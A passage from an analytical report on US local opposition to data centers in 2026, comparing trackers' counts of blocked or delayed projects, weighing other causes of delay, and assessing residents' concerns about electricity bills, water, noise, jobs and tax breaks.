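Opposition could also have lowered the count by becoming stronger. If a county adopts a moratorium before anyone proposes a data center, developers will look elsewhere, and Data Center Watch has no project to list as blocked. Informal resistance can also keep a developer from ever filing an application. In some places, according to the first-quarter report quoted by Rogelberg, "the mere rumor of a data center" was enough to bring residents together. No public dataset can measure this effect, because the projects were never proposed. The timing of recent local actions, at least, doesn't fit the moratorium explanation well. Of the five in Data Center Watch's September newsletter, the two from the second quarter came on June 16 and June 30, too late to have prevented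 many proposals in April and May.

Finally, part of the change may come from how Data Center Watch counted projects. During the first quarter, the number of states where it listed opposition groups rose from 42 to 49, and the number of groups more than doubled. If its analysts were searching more widely, they would also have found more stalled projects, including some that had been in trouble for a while. The second-quarter count would then look lower because they had already counted those older projects. The two counts may also cover different sets of projects, if the second includes only those that Data Center Watch "began tracking" in that quarter.

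The public data don't show whether the first-quarter figures reflect a backlog or a real surge. Heatmap's record for the same quarter is evidence that the surge was at least partly real. My best guess is that the first quarter combined a real peak with some backlog, and that the second quarter is closer to the normal level for 2026.

### Have the groups stopped growing?

The number of opposition groups rose by 437 in the first quarter of 2026 and by 10, or 1%, in the second. Vila's comment in September that "new groups continue to emerge", which TechSpot quotes from Bloomberg, is true but generous, given how small the second-quarter increase was.

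A real wave of organizing would be unlikely to stop this suddenly. A wider search in the first quarter would explain the pattern better, because the analysts would have found many existing groups then and had few left to find afterwards. Rogelberg mentions a national coalition of 500 groups, backed by Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP. If the analysts added names from such a coalition's membership list, hundreds of groups could enter the database at once, but there's no public evidence that they did.

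The small net increase could also reflect a lot of turnover. In the first quarter Data Center Watch called its groups "active", which suggests that it removes inactive ones, and a group often has no reason to continue after it wins. Ten more groups could mean 10 new ones, or 110 new ones and 100 that disbanded. The firm doesn't publish separate counts of new and disbanded groups.

The number of groups also doesn't reflect their size. If a group of 30 neighbors becomes an organization with 3,000 members and a lawyer, it still counts as one group. Vila's biggest surprise in the first quarter, according to Rogelberg, was the growth of the advocacy groups themselves. Vila also expected more disputes to move from town halls to the courts. A few well-funded lawsuits could delay projects for years without adding many groups or signatures.

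The other measure Vila cited was petition signatures. Data Center Watch wrote that the first quarter of 2026 produced nearly as many as the whole second half of 2025. The free material has no signature totals for either quarter of 2026, so nobody outside the firm can compare the quarters, with or without the Nashville Zoo's petition.

Polls are less sensitive to a single campaign. The Next Web reported that a majority of Americans in a Heatmap Pro poll would strongly oppose a data center near their home, while a survey nine months earlier had found the public about evenly divided. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. That question measures how much voters care about data centers, not whether they support or oppose them, and the answers leaned heavily toward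 Democrats. Still, these polls don't suggest that the public lost interest in the spring.

### Was the first quarter a "structural shift"?

Data Center Watch described the first quarter of 2026 as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". Its reasons were that communities had learned tactics that work, legislatures had created regulatory uncertainty, and the number of groups had more than doubled. The Next Web repeated the claim as fact.

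The first quarter of 2026 was a spike in the sense that the second-quarter numbers were much lower, but they didn't return to their 2025 level. In 2025 the average quarter had 12 stalled projects worth $39 billion. The second quarter of 2026 had almost four times as many projects, with a total value about 74% higher. If the first quarter had been only a spike, the numbers should have returned to roughly their earlier level. After a shift, they can fall from the peak but should settle at a higher level than before.

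Some of that higher level probably comes from the wider search, but the other trackers suggest that much of it is real. Relae's third-quarter count was a little more than twice the count from a year earlier. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reported that Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Heatmap's count for the first quarter of 2026 alone was 20, more than three times the quarterly average for 2025.

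Some of the three reasons have held up better than others. The groups haven't disappeared, which is consistent with a lasting change, but their growth in the first quarter may be partly an artifact. The surge in state bills was seasonal, although the laws and moratoriums it produced can last. The claim about tactics is the most plausible, since residents can copy a successful campaign from the next county, but it's also the hardest to measure.

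Data Center Watch's wording deserves little weight when it describes the first quarter of 2026 as a structural shift. The firm had already called the second quarter of 2025 "a turning point", then used the same words for the second half of that year. In September 2026, it announced "a new phase in data center politics" in its newsletter. Opposition did grow through most of this period, but the firm sells quarterly reports and so has a reason to find something new in each one.

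The third-quarter count will be a better test if the analysts search the same way as before. A count of about 45 or more would support the idea of a lasting change, while one closer to 12 would suggest that the first half of 2026 was unusual. A return to 12 seems unlikely given what Heatmap and Relae found for the same months.

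## How much of the delay was caused by local opposition?

Nobody can work out from the public figures how much of the delay local opposition caused. Opposition was probably decisive for most projects that a council voted down or a new zoning ban blocked. Its role in the delays is much less clear, and developers might never have built some of the stalled projects even without opposition.

A large data center needs land, permits, a grid connection, equipment, chips, loans and usually a tenant. A project that residents oppose can also lack several of these. If it stalls, it qualifies for a list of contested projects that stalled, whatever the cause. On its free page for the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch gave local opposition as the cause for all 75 projects and did not separate out other causes, although it had warned in 2025 that such explanations are too simple.

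### Projects with several causes

In the summer of 2026, Energy Storage Solutions dropped its plan for a $19.2 billion AI campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) lists delays, local resistance, investor concerns and talk of a two-year moratorium as background. These factors probably reinforced each other, since a possible moratorium makes investors nervous, and a developer with nervous investors has less reason to sit through another year of hearings. A tracker has to count either all of the $19.2 billion or none of it, and that amount is more than a quarter of Data Center Watch's second-quarter total.

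Developers and headline writers can also give different reasons for the same withdrawal. Diode Ventures, the company behind the data center plan in Peculiar, Missouri, withdrew another one in Henderson County, Texas, in July 2026. Huff (2026), in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*, reported that the company blamed Governor Greg Abbott's tougher stance on data centers in rural areas. Both the backlash and the governor's stance could explain the withdrawal if he was responding to rural voters. But a developer's stated reason isn't conclusive either, since it is easier to tell investors that the governor changed the rules than to admit that the project couldn't find a tenant.

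Tract's $14 billion project in Arizona was the largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report. Gutierrez (2026), who studied the project for Carbon Direct (now called Relae), classifies the case in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* as a veto by city staff. Professional planners in Goodyear and Buckeye wrote formal letters against the project, citing building heights, views and conflicts with their cities' plans. It never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. A residents' coalition was growing at the same time, so residents may well have mattered too. The term "local opposition" covers objections from city staff as well as from residents.

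The best-documented mixed case is Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reconstructed its delays from regulatory filings:

- The campus was to run on two gas-fired power systems. The applicant asked for an emissions cap on each one just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.
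- In March 2026 the state moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It cited about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend the filings.
- Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit far less. The fuel cells still needed gas from a pipeline that didn't exist.
- The state land office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land, and the project lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. In May federal regulators opened a full review.

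Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. They write that organized opposition slowed every step, but in their timeline the comments account for at most part of a three-month extension, while the pipeline accounts for most of the two-year delay. Environmental groups also intervened in the pipeline case, so opposition may have caused some of that delay too. Under Data Center Watch's 2025 definitions, the project would simply be "delayed".

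### What evidence would settle it?

The figures lack a comparison with similar projects that met no opposition. Without one, the number of contested projects that stalled isn't enough to work out how much of the delay opposition caused. Suppose 50 of every 100 contested projects stall, and so do 20 of every 100 uncontested projects of the same size, type and stage. About 20 of the 50 would then have stalled anyway, and opposition would account for the other 30, or 60%. If 40 of every 100 uncontested projects stalled, opposition would account for only 10 of the 50, or 20%.

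Part of the first number exists. Heatmap News reported in October 2026 that developers canceled about half of the projects that had met local backlash during the year. The data for the second number may exist too. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), Heatmap had found at least 99 contested projects among 770 planned ones. Someone would have to follow the other 670 or so and record how many were canceled without local opposition.

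Even then, comparing all contested projects with all uncontested ones would overstate the effect of opposition in some cases, because larger projects are both more contested and more likely to fail for other reasons. A huge campus with its own gas plant attracts more protest than a warehouse-sized building, and it's also harder to power and finance. The uncontested group would also include speculative plans that failed before the neighbors heard of them, which would make opposition look less important than it is.

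A stalled project in Virginia could easily have been held up by either local opposition or a shortage of power. Residents there are well organized, and the state had 11 of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's dataset and nine of the 16 in Data Center Watch's first report. Power is also scarce. Virginia belongs to PJM, the regional grid that Connelly (2026), in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, identifies as most at risk of demand from large users outrunning reliable supply.

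Comparing projects decided by close votes would be a fairer test. Projects that a county board approves 3–2 are probably much like projects that another board refuses 2–3. If developers went on to build only half of the narrowly approved projects, then roughly half of the narrowly refused ones would not have been built even if approved. The comparison would require several years of follow-up and voting records from many counties. It would also measure only the effect of refusals, so it would miss developers who left before a vote.

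Gutierrez doesn't make this kind of comparison. The study covers 46 cases in which opposition was "a primary or substantial cause" and excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as problems with a grid connection. That makes the dataset cleaner than most, but the analyst judged the cause of each case from the public record. Gutierrez states that the study makes no causal claims and doesn't estimate how common such cases are among all proposals.

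Official decisions provide firmer evidence than withdrawals, because the minutes record who rejected the project. Gutierrez's dataset has 30 cancellations, not counting projects that were only stalled or revised. Officials blocked 10 of them through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other 20. By the third quarter of 2026, the share blocked by officials had roughly doubled, to 11 of 16 according to McLaren. The case for blaming local decisions has therefore become stronger, at least for canceled projects. These figures don't show whether the developers could otherwise have found power and money.

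### What else holds data centers up?

Sightline Climate, a data intelligence firm, estimated how many of the projects it knew of that were due to open in 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the firm expected 30% to 50% of these 140 projects, which totaled 16 GW, to slip to 2027 or later. Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Neither Hiar's account nor Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) breaks the estimate down by cause, so we can't tell from it what share of the delay residents caused.

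It does show that delay is common with or without a dispute. Developers failed to finish 26% of the data centers due in 2025. A contested project that runs late may just be doing what a quarter of projects do. (The 26% isn't a fair figure for uncontested projects, though. It includes contested ones, and it covers projects close to opening, while most local fights happen years earlier.)

Sightline was tracking only nine outright cancellations in February. Its analyst Olivia Wang also told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. If so, the number of cancellations is low partly because some developers prefer not to announce failure.

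A July report by another firm, Currence, adds little evidence because it probably repeats Sightline's earlier figures. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gives the report's main figures: 16 GW due in 2026, about 5 GW under construction, 11 GW with no visible progress, and 30% to 50% likely to be late. Sightline had published all of these numbers five months earlier. Two independent databases would be unlikely to agree so exactly, and construction in the meantime should have changed at least one of the figures.

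The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie gives more weight to the limits of the grid. Developers added 25 GW to the planned total in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. The firm's analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel told Fortune (2026) that utilities often lack the grid or generating capacity to serve users as large as data centers quickly enough. He also pointed to speculation. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), new developers with a few very large projects, mostly in the South and Southwest, held 39% of the planned capacity.

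In Wood Mackenzie's next update, for the first quarter of 2026, Connelly reported 36 GW of additions, down 19% from the previous quarter. That implies the previous quarter's total was about 44 GW, not 25. The firm presumably found more projects later, so much of the slowdown it announced in March may have come from incomplete data. The update is still some evidence that proposals were slowing before Data Center Watch's count fell in the second quarter.

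Connelly also found that 53% of projects had passed the permitting stage, but these accounted for only 32% of the capacity. A council or state agency can therefore still stop most of the biggest projects. Local opposition mainly affects projects during permitting, while equipment shortages tend to matter later.

This difference in timing helps sort out some of the competing explanations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, reported that the credit rating firm Moody's considered chip shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition. A shortage of memory chips can leave a finished building half empty, but it's unlikely to make a planning commission vote no, so it explains some of Sightline's delays and very few of Data Center Watch's.

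Financial causes of delay are harder to separate from opposition because money matters at every stage. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, summarized a Financial Times investigation that blamed high interest rates and weak bond markets as well as local campaigns. The newspaper cited the regulatory data firm RegLayer's count of 47 large projects that had fallen through in 2026. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned facilities were feasible.

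Some projects run late for ordinary reasons. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius. The builder promised the first 50 MW in four months, but the work took 10 or 11, which is still fast for the industry. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than putting up the walls. The researchers don't mention protesters in their account of the delay.

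### Were the stalled projects ever going to be built?

Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data center construction. After Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April 2026, a claim spread that half of the US capacity due that year would be late or canceled. They wrote their article to dispute that claim. They think most of that capacity was never really due in 2026.

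They argue that Sightline's list leans toward big public announcements and misses much of the ordinary construction. The list had about 5 GW under construction in the United States, while they counted more than that for the two largest hyperscalers alone. They also argue that most of the supposedly late capacity had only been announced. They estimate that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center, so if a newcomer announces in 2025 that a campus will open in 2026, nobody should use that schedule as a baseline.

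One of their examples is Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. They found no news of it since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, mostly data centers, although the highest demand the grid has ever met is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the data center demand there as "phantom". Connelly classes 86% of Texas utilities' commitments to large users as speculative or in early study.

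The same argument applies to local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that opponents rarely slow a funded project that is under way, but often stop a speculative rezoning "that existed only on paper". They count Compass's part of the Prince William development in Virginia, the largest entry in Data Center Watch's first report, among these paper projects.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree less than the headlines suggest. Sightline said the missing 11 GW had been announced but showed no signs of construction, and that construction normally takes 12 to 18 months. Both firms therefore doubted in the first half of 2026 that much of this capacity would open by December, though Sightline called this a delay and SemiAnalysis called it an unrealistic announcement. Sightline also told Axios that 2026 was on course for a record.

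SemiAnalysis's strongest evidence is that its own forecast barely changed. Over six months, it revised its estimate of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by about 1%, and its estimate for rented data centers by less than 5%. This is good evidence against the claim about 2026, but it doesn't measure the effect of local opposition well. A project that loses a rezoning vote in May 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028, so any damage would show up in forecasts for later years.

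The definition of a serious project is another problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest phase once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. Residents fight over permits, and sometimes over land and power. If a well-funded developer keeps losing those fights, its project will stay in the speculative group, and opposition will appear to stop only speculative projects. The New Mexico case is an exception, since SemiAnalysis accepts that the project was serious and that opposition helped delay it.

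SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to call other forecasts careless. Still, its main point about announcements matches the findings of Wood Mackenzie and Bernstein. All three sell research to investors or energy companies that would lose money by relying on projects that don't exist.

### What this means for the $68 billion

If a developer with no power supply, tenant or loan withdraws a proposal after a protest, the country loses no computing capacity. Data Center Watch can still count the project in its total at the full announced value, and outsiders can't subtract it without a public project list.

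As a rough estimate, if Bernstein's 35% applied to the $68 billion, about $24 billion of it would be investment that developers could really have made. According to Wood Mackenzie's data, 43% of planned US capacity was under active development in early 2026, which would make it about $29 billion. Both percentages describe all planned data centers, and contested ones may be different. A developer who has filed for a rezoning is more serious than one who has only issued a press release, but the most advanced projects already have their permits and are harder to stop.

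The lasting loss is probably smaller still, because some of the $68 billion belongs to delayed projects that will go ahead. Lichtenberg reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began only weeks after the community rejected it. Other projects move, as Tract's did. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that large operators routinely hold land in several places, so a refusal in one county delays a project rather than ending it. This works less well if many counties refuse at once, because the spare sites are refused too.

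Speculative projects inflate the dollar total, while missing investment figures lower it. Heatmap News found that only about 60% of data center projects have a disclosed investment size, and that disclosure is least likely early on, when projects are easiest to stop. There's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### How far do the trackers agree?

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Number |
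|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled after local opposition | 2025 | 25 |
| Heatmap Pro | The same | January to March 2026 | At least 20 |
| Carbon Direct | Large or AI projects canceled, withdrawn or stalled by opposition | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 |
| Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) | Projects stopped by opposition | July to September 2026 | 16 |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed by opposition | April to June 2026 | 45 |
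| RegLayer | Large projects that fell through, for any reason | 2026, to October | 47 |
| Sightline Climate | Canceled projects, for any reason | In its database in February 2026 | 9 |

Heatmap's and Carbon Direct's lists are the most similar. About 30 of Carbon Direct's 46 projects were cancelled, and the rest were stalled or revised. (Gutierrez's five categories add up to 47, so one project probably appears twice.) Heatmap counted at least 51 cancellations from the start of 2024 to March 2026, a slightly shorter period than Carbon Direct's. Much of the gap may come from project size, since Carbon Direct included only projects that were at least 100 MW or that developers described as serving AI.

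These lists aren't independent, however. Carbon Direct used Data Center Watch as a source and cites Heatmap's work. Gutierrez gives the same annual counts as Heatmap for 2024 and 2025, probably taken from Heatmap, and more than 20 cancellations for early 2026. These add up to more than the 46 projects in the dataset. Lichtenberg's article gives the same series, so its appearance in three places may reflect only one count of the projects.

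Two accurate lists can have few projects in common if they count different outcomes. The Spectator (2026) published a count of more than 70 rejections or restrictions in the first four months of 2026, which excluded projects that developers had canceled or withdrawn. Withdrawal was the most common outcome in Carbon Direct's data.

Dividing the cancellations blamed on opposition by RegLayer's total for all causes doesn't give a reliable share. Heatmap counted 20 such cancellations in the first quarter and Relae counted 16 in the third. Together they equal 77% of RegLayer's total of 47, even with nothing included for the second quarter. But RegLayer counted only large projects, and nobody has published a match between the lists, so some of the 36 may not be among the 47.

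The trackers agree that cancellations rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, but even the closest pairs of figures, Heatmap's and Carbon Direct's counts and the dollar totals for the third quarter, differ by a factor of about two. None of the trackers provides a check on the delayed projects among Data Center Watch's 45, because Sightline counts late projects whatever the reason, Carbon Direct has only 14 stalled projects spread over more than two years, and Heatmap's totals leave delays out.

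## Why do residents object, and does the evidence support them?

In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its survey panel to explain in their own words why they would favor or oppose a data center in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic harm such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest were worried about AI itself.

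The evidence supports some of these objections better than others. Data centers have clearly raised electricity costs on the grid that serves the mid-Atlantic, and they bring few permanent jobs for their size. The evidence that they raised electricity bills in the rest of the country is weaker, at least until 2024. Their effect on water depends mostly on the cooling system and the local supply.

### Electricity bills

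A new data center can push other customers' bills up or down. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because power lines and plants cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. For example, a utility that has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and need no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If serving them takes $300 million a year in new lines and plants, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour rises to 10.8 cents, unless the regulator makes the data centers pay for the additions, as large-load tariffs are meant to do.

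Data centers can also raise other customers' bills through wholesale markets. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant gets the same price, which depends on the bid of the most expensive plant needed. Suppose existing customers need 100 MW and that plant's bid is $100 per megawatt, so they pay $10,000. A data center then adds 5 MW of demand, which requires another plant whose bid is $150. The data center pays $750, but the existing customers' bill rises to $15,000, although they use no more than before.

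The best figures on this come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers had caused 38% of the charges from PJM's 2026 auction ($6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion). Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges.

These sums are noticeable for a household. At the 2026 price of $325 per megawatt per day, a home responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $30 a month for capacity. Data centers would account for somewhat less than $11 (38%) of that, because the $6.3 billion includes capacity for the data centers themselves. Techstrong.it reports that without the price cap, the price would have been $554.72, which would raise the same home's charge to about $51.

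Customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet. PJM's market monitor linked $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 capacity auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that developers had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM relies on forecasts because it has to buy capacity years ahead. If many of the projects in those forecasts are never built, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

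Outside PJM, the evidence is more mixed. In *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the cheapest way to meet electricity demand in each hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers. They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide, and by much more near the big clusters. They estimate that by 2028 the increase could be around 20% with moderate construction and 50% if developers build what they have proposed and use it heavily.

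The model's estimate could be too high or too low. It removes the data centers but keeps the same power plants, so it can't show whether the data centers' demand led anyone to build more plants. It also leaves out the cost of new power lines. Nobody publishes how much of their capacity data centers use, and the researchers estimated the capacity itself for about a third of them. Wholesale power is only one part of a retail bill, so a 4% rise in the wholesale price might add 2% to what a household pays.

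Studies of retail prices have tended to find the opposite effect. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, estimates in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) that a doubling of data center capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024. Earlier work by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had found that prices tended to rise less where electricity sales grew more, though this could be because data centers choose places with cheap power. The institute's method corrects for the choice of location and still finds a fall. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, notes that the Berkeley pattern did not hold in PJM.

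These findings can all be true. Until 2024, many utilities had spare capacity, and new customers helped pay for it. Once that capacity runs out, the next customer needs new plants and lines, and prices rise for everyone. The institute's data also end before 2025, when wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion, up 54% from 2024, according to Utility Dive. A study of the years to 2024 is a poor guide to what a 2026 project would do to prices, especially on a grid that is already short of power.

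Averages can hide local increases too. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties before and after their first data center opened. E3 says they found a small average increase in retail rates across some of the counties, and that the effect of today's much larger clusters needs more study.

Residents also worry that utilities will charge them for equipment that only a data center needs. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, explains that utilities compete for data centers by offering discounts, and that a utility with a monopoly can recover the lost money through the rates it charges the public. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites estimates by Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. His estimates of the costs passed on to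 the public in seven states add up to about $4.3 billion, three quarters of it in Virginia and Ohio.

The industry's main reply is that it will cover its own costs. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because one auction sets one price for everybody. The market monitor wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

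Defenders of data centers also argue that critics pick the most alarming forecasts. *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that a widely quoted 25% increase for Virginia was the top of a range whose middle estimate was 7%. The correction is fair, but a 7% increase would still give residents a reason to object. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, instead blames the push for wind and solar power. In most of the country, storm damage and utilities' own capital spending have probably affected prices more than data centers have, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). But wind and solar policy can't explain the market monitor's figures, which isolate the effect of data center demand on the auctions.

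### Water

A data center's water use depends on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapor and carries heat away, and the operator has to replace it. Evaporating a liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 250 MW data center that ran at full power and shed all its heat this way would lose about 9 million liters, or 2.4 million gallons, a day. An average American household uses around 300 gallons a day, so the data center would use as much water as about 8,000 homes and as much electricity as about 200,000 homes. Actual water use is usually lower over a year because cool outside air removes some of the heat, but it peaks in hot weather, when towns tend to have the least water to spare.

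A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the chips and needs little new water once filled, but the site must still release the heat. If fans and chillers release it into the air, the site uses very little water but more electricity. Some designs instead pass the heat to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water. A developer who promises a closed loop may mean either design, so residents would need to know how the heat leaves the building to judge how much water the site will use.

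Power plants use water as well, often far from the data center. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed around 800 billion. The second figure is very high for the amount of electricity, so it presumably includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Even so, switching from evaporative cooling to chillers may save a town's water but increase consumption near a power plant elsewhere. Wind and solar power would avoid most of that increase.

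Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that most of them used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. The industry can fairly cite this against the claim that every data center drains the local water supply. But the finding doesn't show whether a new campus would strain the supply in a dry county, since the campus may be many times larger than the buildings in the study.

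In the spring of 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google described plans and new technology that they said would cut water use sharply, according to Bove. A town can write a daily limit into the permit or the water contract rather than rely on such promises. Without a limit, or at least a published estimate of peak use, residents have good reason to be suspicious.

### Noise, air pollution and land

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and much of their sound is a low hum that passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched noise. Many local noise limits use a scale that gives low frequencies less weight, so a data center can comply and still keep people awake. But the effect is very local, because sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. A wide buffer or quieter equipment can solve the problem for most homes, but people next to the fence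 may have a serious complaint even if the rest of the town hears nothing.

Air pollution depends mainly on whether the site generates its own power. Backup generators usually burn diesel, which produces soot and nitrogen oxides, but most run only for tests and emergencies. A gas plant that powers the data center pollutes all year. The original plan for Project Jupiter in New Mexico included such gas systems, and Oracle's later switch to fuel cells partly addressed the objection.

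Data centers that buy power from the grid also cause pollution, but at the power plants that supply them. Kay and colleagues found that the extra demand brought more expensive and, in many cases, dirtier plants into use. People who live near those plants get the pollution and usually have no vote on the data center.

Many people don't want a data center on the proposed site. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (August 2026), a set of polling results, reported that Americans would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data center on it. No study can show this preference to be mistaken. It weakens the industry's argument that a data center brings less traffic than the warehouse or housing estate that might otherwise go there, because that comparison won't persuade people who would rather the land stay empty.

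The claim that data centers lower property values is harder to judge. Homes near data centers may be more expensive than average because developers build close to cities, highways and fiber-optic cables. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas. A fair test would compare the prices of nearby homes before and after an announcement with the prices of similar homes elsewhere over the same period. The effect could easily go either way, since noise might put off a family, while the owner of a large farm next door might hope to sell to the next developer. Findings from the dense suburbs of northern Virginia also may not apply to rural counties, where developers plan most of the new sites.

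### Jobs and tax breaks

Jobs are the main reason people give for wanting a data center. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of supporters mentioned them, and 13% mentioned tax revenue. According to the Virginia audit commission, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 full-time workers once it opens, around half of them contractors. Supporters tend to count the construction jobs and opponents the jobs in the decades that follow, so both can cite accurate figures.

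Tax breaks make this more contentious. Kay and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gargano and Giacoletti, which found that state incentives influence where companies build data centers and how much they invest, but found no matching increase in local tech jobs. The influence on location and investment supports the industry's argument that a state without incentives will lose projects to its neighbors. It's less encouraging for the country as a whole, because states may be paying to move the same data centers around.

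According to Benzinga's *New Research Shows Billion-Dollar Data Centers Enrich Metro Areas*, Yue and Zeng found that metropolitan counties captured most of the gains in employment, wages and business activity from data centers, while many rural counties saw only limited improvement. This is probably because cities already have the electricians, engineers and suppliers that data centers need, whereas in small counties these people drive in from elsewhere and take their wages home. The finding gives some support to rural residents who doubt the promises about jobs.

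The industry's best local argument is tax revenue. A county may charge property tax on a data center's large stock of expensive equipment, and the center adds few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. The gain can be large if the local government hasn't waived most of the tax. To judge the benefit, residents need the net figure after exemptions and any public spending on roads or pipes, but announcements rarely include it.

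The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would persuade them to support one. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or about 16% of the value of an average project in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count. But 22% of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million or would accept no amount. Answers to hypothetical questions about money are unreliable, and some people may have named a high price as a way of saying no. Still, the results suggest that many opponents object to the terms of the deal and could accept a better one.

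The national case for data centers is about AI. Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors the technology industry. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), he compares data centers to highways and argues that blocking data centers would leave the country with less investment and a weaker position in AI. But highways benefited the whole country while the neighborhoods beside them got the noise. People who live near data centers likewise have little reason to be persuaded by national benefits unless some of the money reaches them.

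### Distrust of AI and its owners

Some opponents object to AI itself and would oppose a data center even if it were silent, used no water and paid all its own costs. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that many people now see data centers as "the embodiment of AI" and believe that stopping them is the way to stop AI. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, an advisory firm, 67% were concerned about rising energy bills, 59% were unhappy that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, and only about half were concerned about the local environment.

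The same survey produced the widely repeated finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. Later in the same article, however, Bove describes the 8% as Americans who know for sure there is a data center near their home, out of 23% who think there might be. Pew Research Center, which compared the locations of data centers with where people live, found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. The 8% therefore seems to measure partly how many people have noticed a data center near them. It is also of little use for understanding people who are fighting a proposed data center, because theirs hasn't been built yet.

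Most opponents probably have no direct experience of a large data center. Pew also found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's opinions. This could mean that the harm to neighbors is usually small. But many existing data centers are ordinary buildings in cities, so their neighbors' views are weak evidence of what it is like to live beside a 1 GW campus with its own gas plant.

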